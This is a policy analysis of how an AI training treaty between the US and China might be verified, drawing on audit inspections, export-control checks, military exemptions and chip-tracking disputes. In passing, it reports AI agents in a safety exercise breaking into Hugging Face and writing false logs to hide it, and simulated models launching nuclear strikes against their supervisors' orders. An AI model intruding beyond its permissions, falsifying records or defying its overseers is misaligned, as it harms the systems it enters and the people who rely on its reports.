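The two sides agreed on a "view only" procedure for restricted data, such as information that identifies individuals, but the agreement did not allow anyone to withhold or black out audit records for any reason, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The procedure is a mild form of managed access, because it limits how inspectors handle a record without hiding what the record contains. The Chinese regulator defended the concession by saying that audit papers generally contain no state secrets or large sets of user data, an argument that would be hard to make about an AI laboratory's experiment logs.

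Some of the most sensitive companies left the New York Stock Exchange before the inspectors arrived. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced their departure two weeks before the agreement. Winston & Strawn read this as a likely signal that Beijing would put the security of its data ahead of access to American investors. A company can leave a stock exchange and stay in business, but a laboratory could escape an AI treaty's inspections only by giving up frontier AI or breaking the treaty.

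### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong between September and November 2022 to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The inspectors first picked five audits, then added one at each firm after learning about work the firms had done for other auditors. They added an eighth because of something one firm disclosed on the first day. To test the agreement, they included types of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies.

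The inspectors read thousands of pages and asked for two large transfers of documents, one halfway through the visit and one at the end. Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB had sent its list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the agreement, and finished taking their testimony on schedule on 11 November. According to the PCAOB (2022), Chinese authorities withheld nothing the inspectors requested. The PCAOB voted on 15 December to withdraw its finding of obstruction.

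The PCAOB was judging its own success, and a finding of failure would have moved companies worth $1.3 trillion closer to a trading ban. But its inspectors found many apparent faults in the audits, similar in type and number to those they find on first visits to other countries. They would probably have found fewer if Chinese officials had cleaned up the audit papers beforehand.

Access has continued since then. In 2023 a team returned to Hong Kong to review the audits of about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi and Tencent Music, according to Taipei Times (2023). The PCAOB has also punished accounting firms in China. One of them, Haoxin, had approved a client's accounts a day after being hired, relying mostly on the previous auditor's draft papers. The PCAOB barred Haoxin from taking new clients and made it pay for an independent monitor, according to *Chair Williams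 Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*. By September 2025 inspectors were in their fourth year and had reported serious failings at every firm they had inspected in China and Hong Kong.

American officials are less satisfied than they were in 2022. About 70 companies from mainland China listed in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and most used auditors outside China. The PCAOB's acting chair identified this as something to examine closely in a speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*. In February 2026 SEC Chair Paul Atkins told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). The new leaders would also look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to MLex's *US SEC’s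 Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit by a head of the agency. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022 American inspectors had to stay in Hong Kong. China widened their access despite tariffs and export controls, which suggests that it can tolerate American inspectors when political relations are bad if Chinese companies benefit.

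### The laws an AI inspector would meet

Several Chinese laws that complicated the audit inspections would also apply to AI inspections. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts the export of data that the government considers important. It also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law limits even transfers between the mainland and Hong Kong, including those between offices of the same company. An American team could be allowed to read a training log in Shanghai but not to take a copy home.

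China's law on state secrets covers science and technology as well as defence, and Chinese authorities decide what is secret. They could classify a laboratory's methods after a treaty had promised access to them. Individuals face a separate risk, because in 2023 China widened its espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. An engineer would want a written guarantee that explaining a training run to an American inspector was legal.

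The 2019 revision of China's securities law applies only to securities, but it shows how Beijing might write a rule for AI. It bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China, and it bars anyone from sending them securities documents without the Chinese regulator's consent. The audit agreement got around the ban on direct collection by sending the papers through Chinese officials.

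These laws let Beijing control access without forcing it to refuse. Most of the prohibitions have an exception for official approval, and the government can change a rule that prevents it from granting access. Chinese regulators began revising the 2009 audit rules in April 2022, while they were still negotiating. The version that took effect in March 2023 no longer required Chinese officials to lead inspections. An American president would have less freedom, because companies in the United States can demand a warrant.

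Chinese technology companies are also used to inspections by their own government. Rules that took effect on 1 October 2026 let police check whether network operators keep the required logs, how they manage recommendation algorithms and whether they have fixed known security flaws. With three days' notice, police can also try to break into many of these networks remotely, according to National Law Review's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026). Chinese AI companies would therefore have less to fear from being inspected than from an American competitor learning what the inspectors found.

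An AI treaty could copy the audit arrangement and have Chinese officials collect the records for American inspectors, but the inspectors would have to trust those officials to hand over everything. The PCAOB could take that risk because it was checking private accounting firms, and a missing file would at worst conceal a bad audit. Under an AI treaty, the officials collecting the records might themselves be hiding a forbidden training run.

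### American visits to Chinese buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of American products with military uses. It sometimes sends an official to a foreign buyer for an end-use check, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using the product as it promised. Under a 2004 understanding, BIS has to ask China's Commerce Ministry for checks in China, and the ministry arranges the visit and accompanies the American official.

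For years the ministry could prevent a check by not arranging it. Getting the ministry to take part was "challenging to say the least", according to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. BIS could respond to delays with the modest penalty of putting the buyer on its Unverified List, which meant more paperwork for American suppliers and the loss of some licensing exemptions.

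On 7 October 2022 BIS set deadlines for checks on foreign buyers. If a foreign government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS generally starts adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, the buyer goes on the Entity List, and American suppliers then need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Matthew Axelrod, the senior BIS enforcement official, said the aim was to stop buyers from diverting American technology in ways that could harm national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS adds 31 including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022). That day BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that the second 60 days began immediately for those already on the list.

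The ministry began arranging visits, and in December BIS removed another 27 organisations, most of them Chinese, after confirming that they were genuine, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. As with the audits, Beijing cooperated when Chinese companies faced a specific penalty by a set date.

Cooperation did not protect every company. YMTC, a large maker of memory chips, was among the 31 additions in October. In December BIS moved it to the Entity List, saying it might supply other companies under American restrictions, such as Huawei. Beijing could conclude that Washington may punish a company whether or not it allows checks, which weakens the incentive to allow them.

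These visits would also be poor protection against a government that wanted to hide something. The Chinese ministry knows where the Americans are going, and a buyer has up to 120 days before the heavier penalty applies. That is enough time to move a few racks of AI chips to another building or finish a training run.

### The dispute over tracking Nvidia's chips

An end-use check shows where a chip was on one day. Since 2022 the United States has banned sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought some in anyway. American politicians therefore want to use the chips themselves to help verify their location, for example by timing their replies to a trusted server. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on advanced chips within six months of becoming law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action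 Plan recommended exploring the idea.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and had agreed only weeks before the summons to let them resume. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking chips and said that, according to American experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

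Beijing treated location checks, backdoors and kill switches as one threat, though they do different things. A location check uses a chip's response to a timing signal to estimate roughly where it is. A backdoor could reveal what the chip is working on, and a kill switch could stop it. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip with location checks has no backdoor or kill switch, particularly if the manufacturer can update the chip's software later. Attestation raises the same problem of trust.

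Beijing may have had a commercial motive too. After the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The two motives are compatible, since a government worried about foreign control of its computers has a security reason to support domestic suppliers. Either way, the dispute makes China seem less likely to accept Plan A's "continue" messages, since Beijing objected strongly to the mere possibility of remote shutdown in chips it was free not to buy.

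In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department set the other conditions in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Nvidia may sell Chinese customers no more than half as many as it sells in the United States, and must show that American buyers will not run short. Chinese buyers must not use the chips for military purposes, and must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised use over the internet.

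American officials can check most of these conditions in the United States by testing chips and reading sales records. The conditions on military use and remote customers are the hardest to verify and matter most for an AI treaty. For those, officials rely largely on the buyer's promises, and none of the conditions places a resident inspector in a Chinese data centre. Testing in the United States also means that Americans handle the chips before they reach China, which would not reassure a buyer who already feared tampering.

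Beijing hesitated to accept the offer. Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country, but the government approved a first batch of purchases later that month. It was deciding how much China should depend on American chips while Chinese AI companies were asking for more of them.

### Why the same pressure may not work for AI inspections

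Washington gave up very little in these cases. No Chinese official gained regular access to a sensitive American company, so the objections that American intelligence agencies raised to the INF inspections never came up. An AI treaty would probably have to be reciprocal. Reciprocity could make the treaty easier for Beijing to accept, because it would no longer look like a concession to American law, but would make it much harder for Washington to accept.

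The secrets at stake were also mostly commercial. Audit papers might reveal a company's customers or financial weaknesses, but would rarely help an enemy in a war. When Beijing thought a company's records were too sensitive, the company could stop selling shares in New York. The audit agreement is therefore good evidence that China will let Americans read private companies' confidential records, but only weak evidence that it would let them into a data centre that also serves the armed forces.

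American pressure worked best on companies that had business to lose and a government that wanted to protect them. A trading ban would have hurt Chinese companies far more than the United States, and Congress had written it into law, so Beijing could not hope to bargain it away with a friendlier president. The PCAOB can also restore its finding of obstruction whenever China blocks an inspection. The penalty for blocking AI inspectors would be less credible if it meant ending the treaty and resuming a race that both governments had wanted to stop.

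American stock markets still attract Chinese companies, with 70 new listings in 2025, although Beijing is steering companies towards exchanges at home. American leverage from chip exports is weakening faster than its leverage from stock listings. At the start of 2026 Chinese manufacturers still made slower AI chips than Nvidia, and fewer of them, so access to American chips still had some value. But a company that trains its models on Huawei chips does not need an American export licence, so Washington could not threaten to withhold one if Beijing refused to admit American inspectors.

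## Exemptions for military and intelligence AI

International rules on AI usually exempt military work. These exemptions do little harm in existing rules, which mostly cover civilian products and discussions between governments. In a treaty limiting frontier AI, a similar exemption could let the United States or China train a forbidden model on chips that inspectors are not allowed to visit.

### What the existing exemptions leave out

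The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the clause that excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation doing the work, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. One of the EU's reasons, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is a more appropriate framework for defence, although no treaty limits how anyone trains military AI.

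The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. According to Modulos' *AI governance for defense and national security*, a page from a compliance software vendor, the Act still covers mixed-purpose systems and military systems later reused for civilian work. The boundary is also unclear in policing. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not.

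The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The United States signed it that September, and China took no part in the negotiations. Article 3 of the convention excludes more than the EU's clause does. The European Commission (2025) explains that Article 3 leaves out national defence, national security activities, and research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Governments relying on the national-security exclusion must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the national-security exclusion a "blanket exemption".

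The research exclusion would weaken a treaty on training more than the military exclusion would. Developers train a model before anyone can use it, so copying the research exclusion would exempt nearly every training run, including civilian ones.

The UN's military exclusion is the broadest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual dialogue on AI. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), confines both to "the non-military domain". In one June draft from the negotiations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), the phrase only described an earlier UN agreement on digital technology. The next draft applied it to the resolution itself, and the final text applied it to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The panel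 summarises existing research and has no power to inspect anything, so the exclusion restricts only what its members may discuss.

These clauses all depend on what an AI system is for, which is hard to tell during training. A company can train a general-purpose model and decide afterwards whether to sell it to hospitals, an army or both. If a treaty on training used the same test, a government could exempt a training run by calling it military.

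### The declarations on military AI

Governments discuss military AI separately from other AI and have agreed only on principles. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, under which governments should test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

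The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed "Pathways to Action" at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended the Spanish summit, 40 had endorsed its text by the end of the month.

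Some delegates blamed the poor result on tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that the United States and China also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. China's representative still promised closer communication with other countries on military AI, according to *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

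None of these declarations provides for inspections. Each government judges its own compliance, so signing constrains them little, yet by 2026 neither power was willing to sign. The A Coruña text also omitted a proposal for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS adds that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

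The declarations are weaker evidence about a limit on training, because they concern how armed forces use AI. Military use is much harder to check than training, where chips and compute can at least be counted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. No comparable measurement shows that an AI system will behave dangerously in a war.

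### Shared models, staff and data centres

The largest American AI developers also work for the armed forces. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it began offering a version of Google's Gemini to its roughly three million staff. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships in which arms manufacturers build military applications on AI companies' frontier models.

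Much military and intelligence AI work uses models that companies developed for general use. An engineer who makes a commercial model better at writing software also improves the version that the Pentagon buys. A treaty could not classify her work as purely civilian or purely military, and inspectors who read her experiment logs would learn about both the commercial and the military versions.

China's armed forces use civilian AI too. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. In 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. This claim is harder to assess than the paper because the United States had an interest in making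 it and published little to support it. But the Llama project shows that armed forces can use a civilian model without its developer's help or knowledge.

Data centres are easier to separate than models or staff, at least when they only run models. American intelligence agencies already keep secret work on isolated computers. In 2024 Microsoft installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for them on a network with no connection to the internet. OpenAI had trained the model on ordinary commercial computers, and only the finished copy had to be on the isolated network. An agency that uses AI this way needs a closed site to run models, but not necessarily to train them.

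### How large an exemption would defeat a training limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, about 125 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, and the United States exempts 500,000 H100-class chips for military use. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, so together they perform 2 × 10²⁰ per second. At that rate, they would reach the treaty's limit in about 29 days.

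The exempt chips would presumably be in use for other work. But if the armed forces diverted only a tenth of them, the run would still take less than ten months. The table shows how long the run would take with smaller exemptions, and also includes the much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP from the MIRI draft. Each exemption is given as a share of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

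| Exempt chips | Share of world total | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2.5% | 29 days | 83 minutes |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 145 days | 7 hours |
| 40,000 | 0.2% | 1 year | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 40 years | 29 days |

An exemption of 40,000 chips would therefore defeat the higher limit within a year. The number of chips that could safely be exempted also falls over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year. If that continued, about 13,000 chips could match the forbidden model in a one-year run that began a year after the treaty, and about 4,400 could do so in a run that began two years after it. A ban on research would slow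 this decline, but inspectors could not enforce the ban at exempt sites.

A limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could probably remain effective if a few thousand chips were exempt for two or three years, but not if tens of thousands were. The MIRI draft's limit could hardly remain effective with any exemption, because 80 chips would reach it in a year.

Plan A seems to tolerate far more. Under it, each side might be hiding 1% of the world's AI compute, enough to finish the run in this example in about five days. But Plan A judges the risk by whether a secret project could gain a decisive advantage. A treaty that only had to prevent such an advantage could allow a larger exemption than one that banned every run above a fixed size.

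Exempt chips would still be a risk if they were divided among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips might train a large model together over a network. A hundred such sites would hold the 500,000 chips in the example, so any cap on exempt chips has to apply to the country's total.

### Why governments would still want one

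A military or intelligence agency could object to inspectors even if it was obeying a treaty and had nothing to hide about AI development, because its data centres hold secrets unrelated to how models are trained. An enemy could use their locations to choose targets. The number of chips suggests how many intercepted messages or satellite images the agency can process, and a sudden rise in activity might reveal that an operation is about to begin.

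A treaty might also cover some military computers by accident. The MIRI draft acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may own data centres that exceed its 16-chip threshold but do no AI work, and may not want those sites monitored.

An agreement may also be impossible without an exemption, as was the case with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither the United States nor China is likely to open its most secret computers to inspectors under a first treaty on AI.

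Military AI is one of the things a treaty might most need to restrain, which is another reason not to exempt it. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later experiments with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Simulations are a poor guide to how armed forces would use these models, but these results give little reason to exempt military systems.

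An exemption could also lead developers that want to keep training to seek defence contracts and move their runs to exempt sites. Each government would know that this could happen in the other country, and would have to plan as if the other's exempt chips were being used for the most dangerous work they could perform.

### Excluding military sites completely

A treaty could copy the EU's approach and exclude everything military. This would be the easiest exemption for both governments to accept, but it would make a training limit almost worthless, because neither side would know how many chips the other had exempted or whether those chips were training a model.

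The MIRI draft has no such exclusion, but its rules on challenge inspections could have a similar effect. The executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own undeclared site. No single country can do that under the chemical weapons treaty. A veto would look suspicious, but a government hiding a forbidden run would probably accept that to avoid being caught.

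### Separate military sites with a declared number of chips

Inspectors could stay out of military sites if each government declared how many chips those sites held. The other side would check the number by subtraction. Suppose production and import records show that a country has 3 million chips, and inspectors count 2.97 million at civilian sites. The remaining 30,000 should match the number declared for military sites.

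Small errors in a country's chip count can hide a dangerous number of chips. If the records missed 1% of the country's chips, another 30,000 could be in a secret data centre, which would double the real exemption. Current records are much worse, since more than a fifth of the world's frontier chips have no known corporate owner. Monitoring chip factories would make the count more reliable for new chips, but those would take years to replace the old ones.

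Subtraction also works only if civilian and military chips are in different buildings, which is another reason for the proposal to keep AI data centres away from military installations. The MIRI draft would also discourage owners from housing AI chips with unrelated computers. It cites START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier.

In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centres. Inspectors would have to enter a military base to visit one of these, and the Air Force would have a good reason to keep them out. Building the data centres elsewhere would solve that problem, but a treaty would also need a rule about who may rent the chips.

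### Managed access to military sites

Inspectors could instead enter military data centres under managed access. The MIRI draft allows something like this at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security.

Inspectors could count the chips to confirm the declared total and examine the cables to learn something about what the chips can do. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could then run models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code.

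At the speed assumed in the example, one group of 128 chips would need about 300 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A government could therefore exempt many thousands of chips for running models with little risk of exceeding that limit. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same arrangement would fail because a single group would reach the limit in about seven and a half months.

Slow cables could also become less effective as methods of training over weak connections improve. And they would not stop a military site from running thousands of AI agents that carry out AI research, the activity Choussat and Khoja most want to forbid. To rule that out, inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, which is what an intelligence agency would least like to show them.

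Two provisions of the MIRI draft would make managed access harder for a defence ministry to accept. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so a note by a neutral inspector in an American intelligence facility would reach the Chinese government. And if the technical body decided its methods could not provide enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Few armed forces would let a treaty organisation switch off computers they might need in a war. A workable version would have to limit inspectors' reports to the number of chips, the state of the wiring and any violation.

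### Sealed sites that release only a signed statement

The least revealing arrangement would be a site that nobody enters after an initial inspection. Security processors attached to the chips would record the work and sign a statement that no training run had exceeded the limit, which is all the other government would learn.

Verification then depends on the processors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that rivals could rely on existing commercial designs, which companies develop in a hurry and to withstand much less serious threats. Even an open design might contain a deliberate flaw. They mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

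One proposal is for the two sides to design a processor together and justify every design choice to each other. Another is for each side to supply its own processor, with the chip locking if their outputs differed. Neither government would have to trust the other's hardware, though both would still have to trust the casing around it. One answer is to put one side's casing inside the other's. A military commander might worry more about the lock, since a fault in a rival's processor, or a deliberate trick, could shut down the site.

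Someone would also have to monitor the factory that makes the devices. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a government secretly added 1,000 altered devices to production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That might deter a large fraud, but if only ten devices were altered, the chance would fall to 1%. A few altered devices could not train a large model, but even one might let someone copy a protected model out of the site.

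The technology is not ready. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. A year later, the MIRI draft reported no significant progress that its authors knew of and projected that chip security would need two to five more years of work. Inspectors would also need a reliable count of the chips outside the sealed site.

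For a treaty in the next few years, the most promising exemption is probably one for a small, declared number of military chips, wired so that they can run models but not train large ones, with occasional managed visits to check the number of chips and the cables. Both governments would have to do all large-scale training, including for military models, at inspected sites. The armed forces could then add secret data only in small training runs at the exempt sites. It is uncertain whether they would accept this, because a general who believes that AI will decide the next war may want a better model than the treaty allows.

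## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed about AI

The United States and China have held official talks about AI since 2024. They have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and have promised to keep talking about AI's risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But neither government has gained the right to inspect anything on the other's territory.

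### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published no joint statement. Afterwards the American side said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two countries held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

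Biden and Xi made a more definite commitment in Lima that November, agreeing that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment would be very hard to verify because an inspector would have to see how a launch order travels from the leader to the missile crews and how much of that process depends on software. Both governments guard this information at least as closely as anything in an AI laboratory. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

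During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed at a news conference that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments (Gong, 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). At that stage, the two governments had announced the agreement only in Bessent's interview and Guo's answer. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May covers aircraft, beef and poultry in some detail but does not mention AI.

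Observers disagreed about how much to expect. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by DigiChina at Stanford, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Diplomats and science officials had shaped the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators were coordinating the new ones. Fudan University explains that the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel, and it expects their role to shift the talks towards export controls and the governance of models. Trade negotiators can offer concessions that arms control officials cannot, but they have much less experience of writing inspection rules.

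### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last day, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. (The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.) Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese account, gives the same two commitments but calls the technology AI.

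China's Commerce Ministry added that the dialogue was part of the trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue agreement is the firmest the two governments have made on AI, since both published it in nearly the same words, but it contains very little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

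Incidents in summer 2026 had made a channel seem more urgent. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and made false log entries to hide what they had done. The Australian government later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health data portals. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to use the channel is an agent from one country gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other.

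If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Chinese engineers could examine the damage on their own network, but the evidence of who gave the agent its instructions would be in the American company's records. Beijing would have to believe Washington or ask to see those records. The channel could therefore create demand for limited inspections after an incident, although neither government has proposed any.

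On 10 November Bessent described the next steps in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group. He said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The two countries can compare testing methods without showing each other any models, but this might still be the most useful part of the dialogue for a future treaty, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both governments agreed on how to measure them.

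### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, since Xi was speaking about AI in general.

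Bessent's wording was inconsistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as first speaking of "any military decisions", then saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave drones to choose each target. The difference will matter to armed forces. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

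Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that it needs to define clearly which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An inspector would have trouble detecting this, because a human who approves every recommendation within seconds is still formally involved.

The three-way declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin signed the same day does not mention AI, but it gives some idea of how the leaders feel about outside authority. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) quotes a passage about international courts that calls "the principle of state consent" and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance". Inspections under a treaty also depend on consent, so the principle would not rule them out, but a government that agrees to challenge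 inspections consents before it knows where the inspectors will want to go. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Chinese account of the Trump-Xi meeting also included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. The United States had not published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The two presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

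### The American position

Trump has said different things to different audiences. Before the September summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. After the trip, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also announced that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but did not say what they were.

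These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules made by an international body. A deal with Xi alone would not be "globalist" in that sense, and Trump has plainly enjoyed negotiating with him. But Chinese inspectors in American laboratories would be a form of control, and the companies would probably tell Trump that the inspectors were reducing the value of their research. His remarks leave room for a bilateral agreement on AI, but almost none for one with intrusive inspections.

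The administration's main fear is losing its lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said on 20 November. He argued that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. The first claim is hard to accept as stated, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, though he may have meant deliberate attacks. The second is a stronger argument against the United States slowing down alone than against a limit on both countries. But a shared limit would still let China reach the same level as the United States, which a government determined to stay ahead would dislike.

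Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. But the lead also gives Washington more to lose from inspections, so it may be willing to talk about AI but reluctant to open American laboratories.

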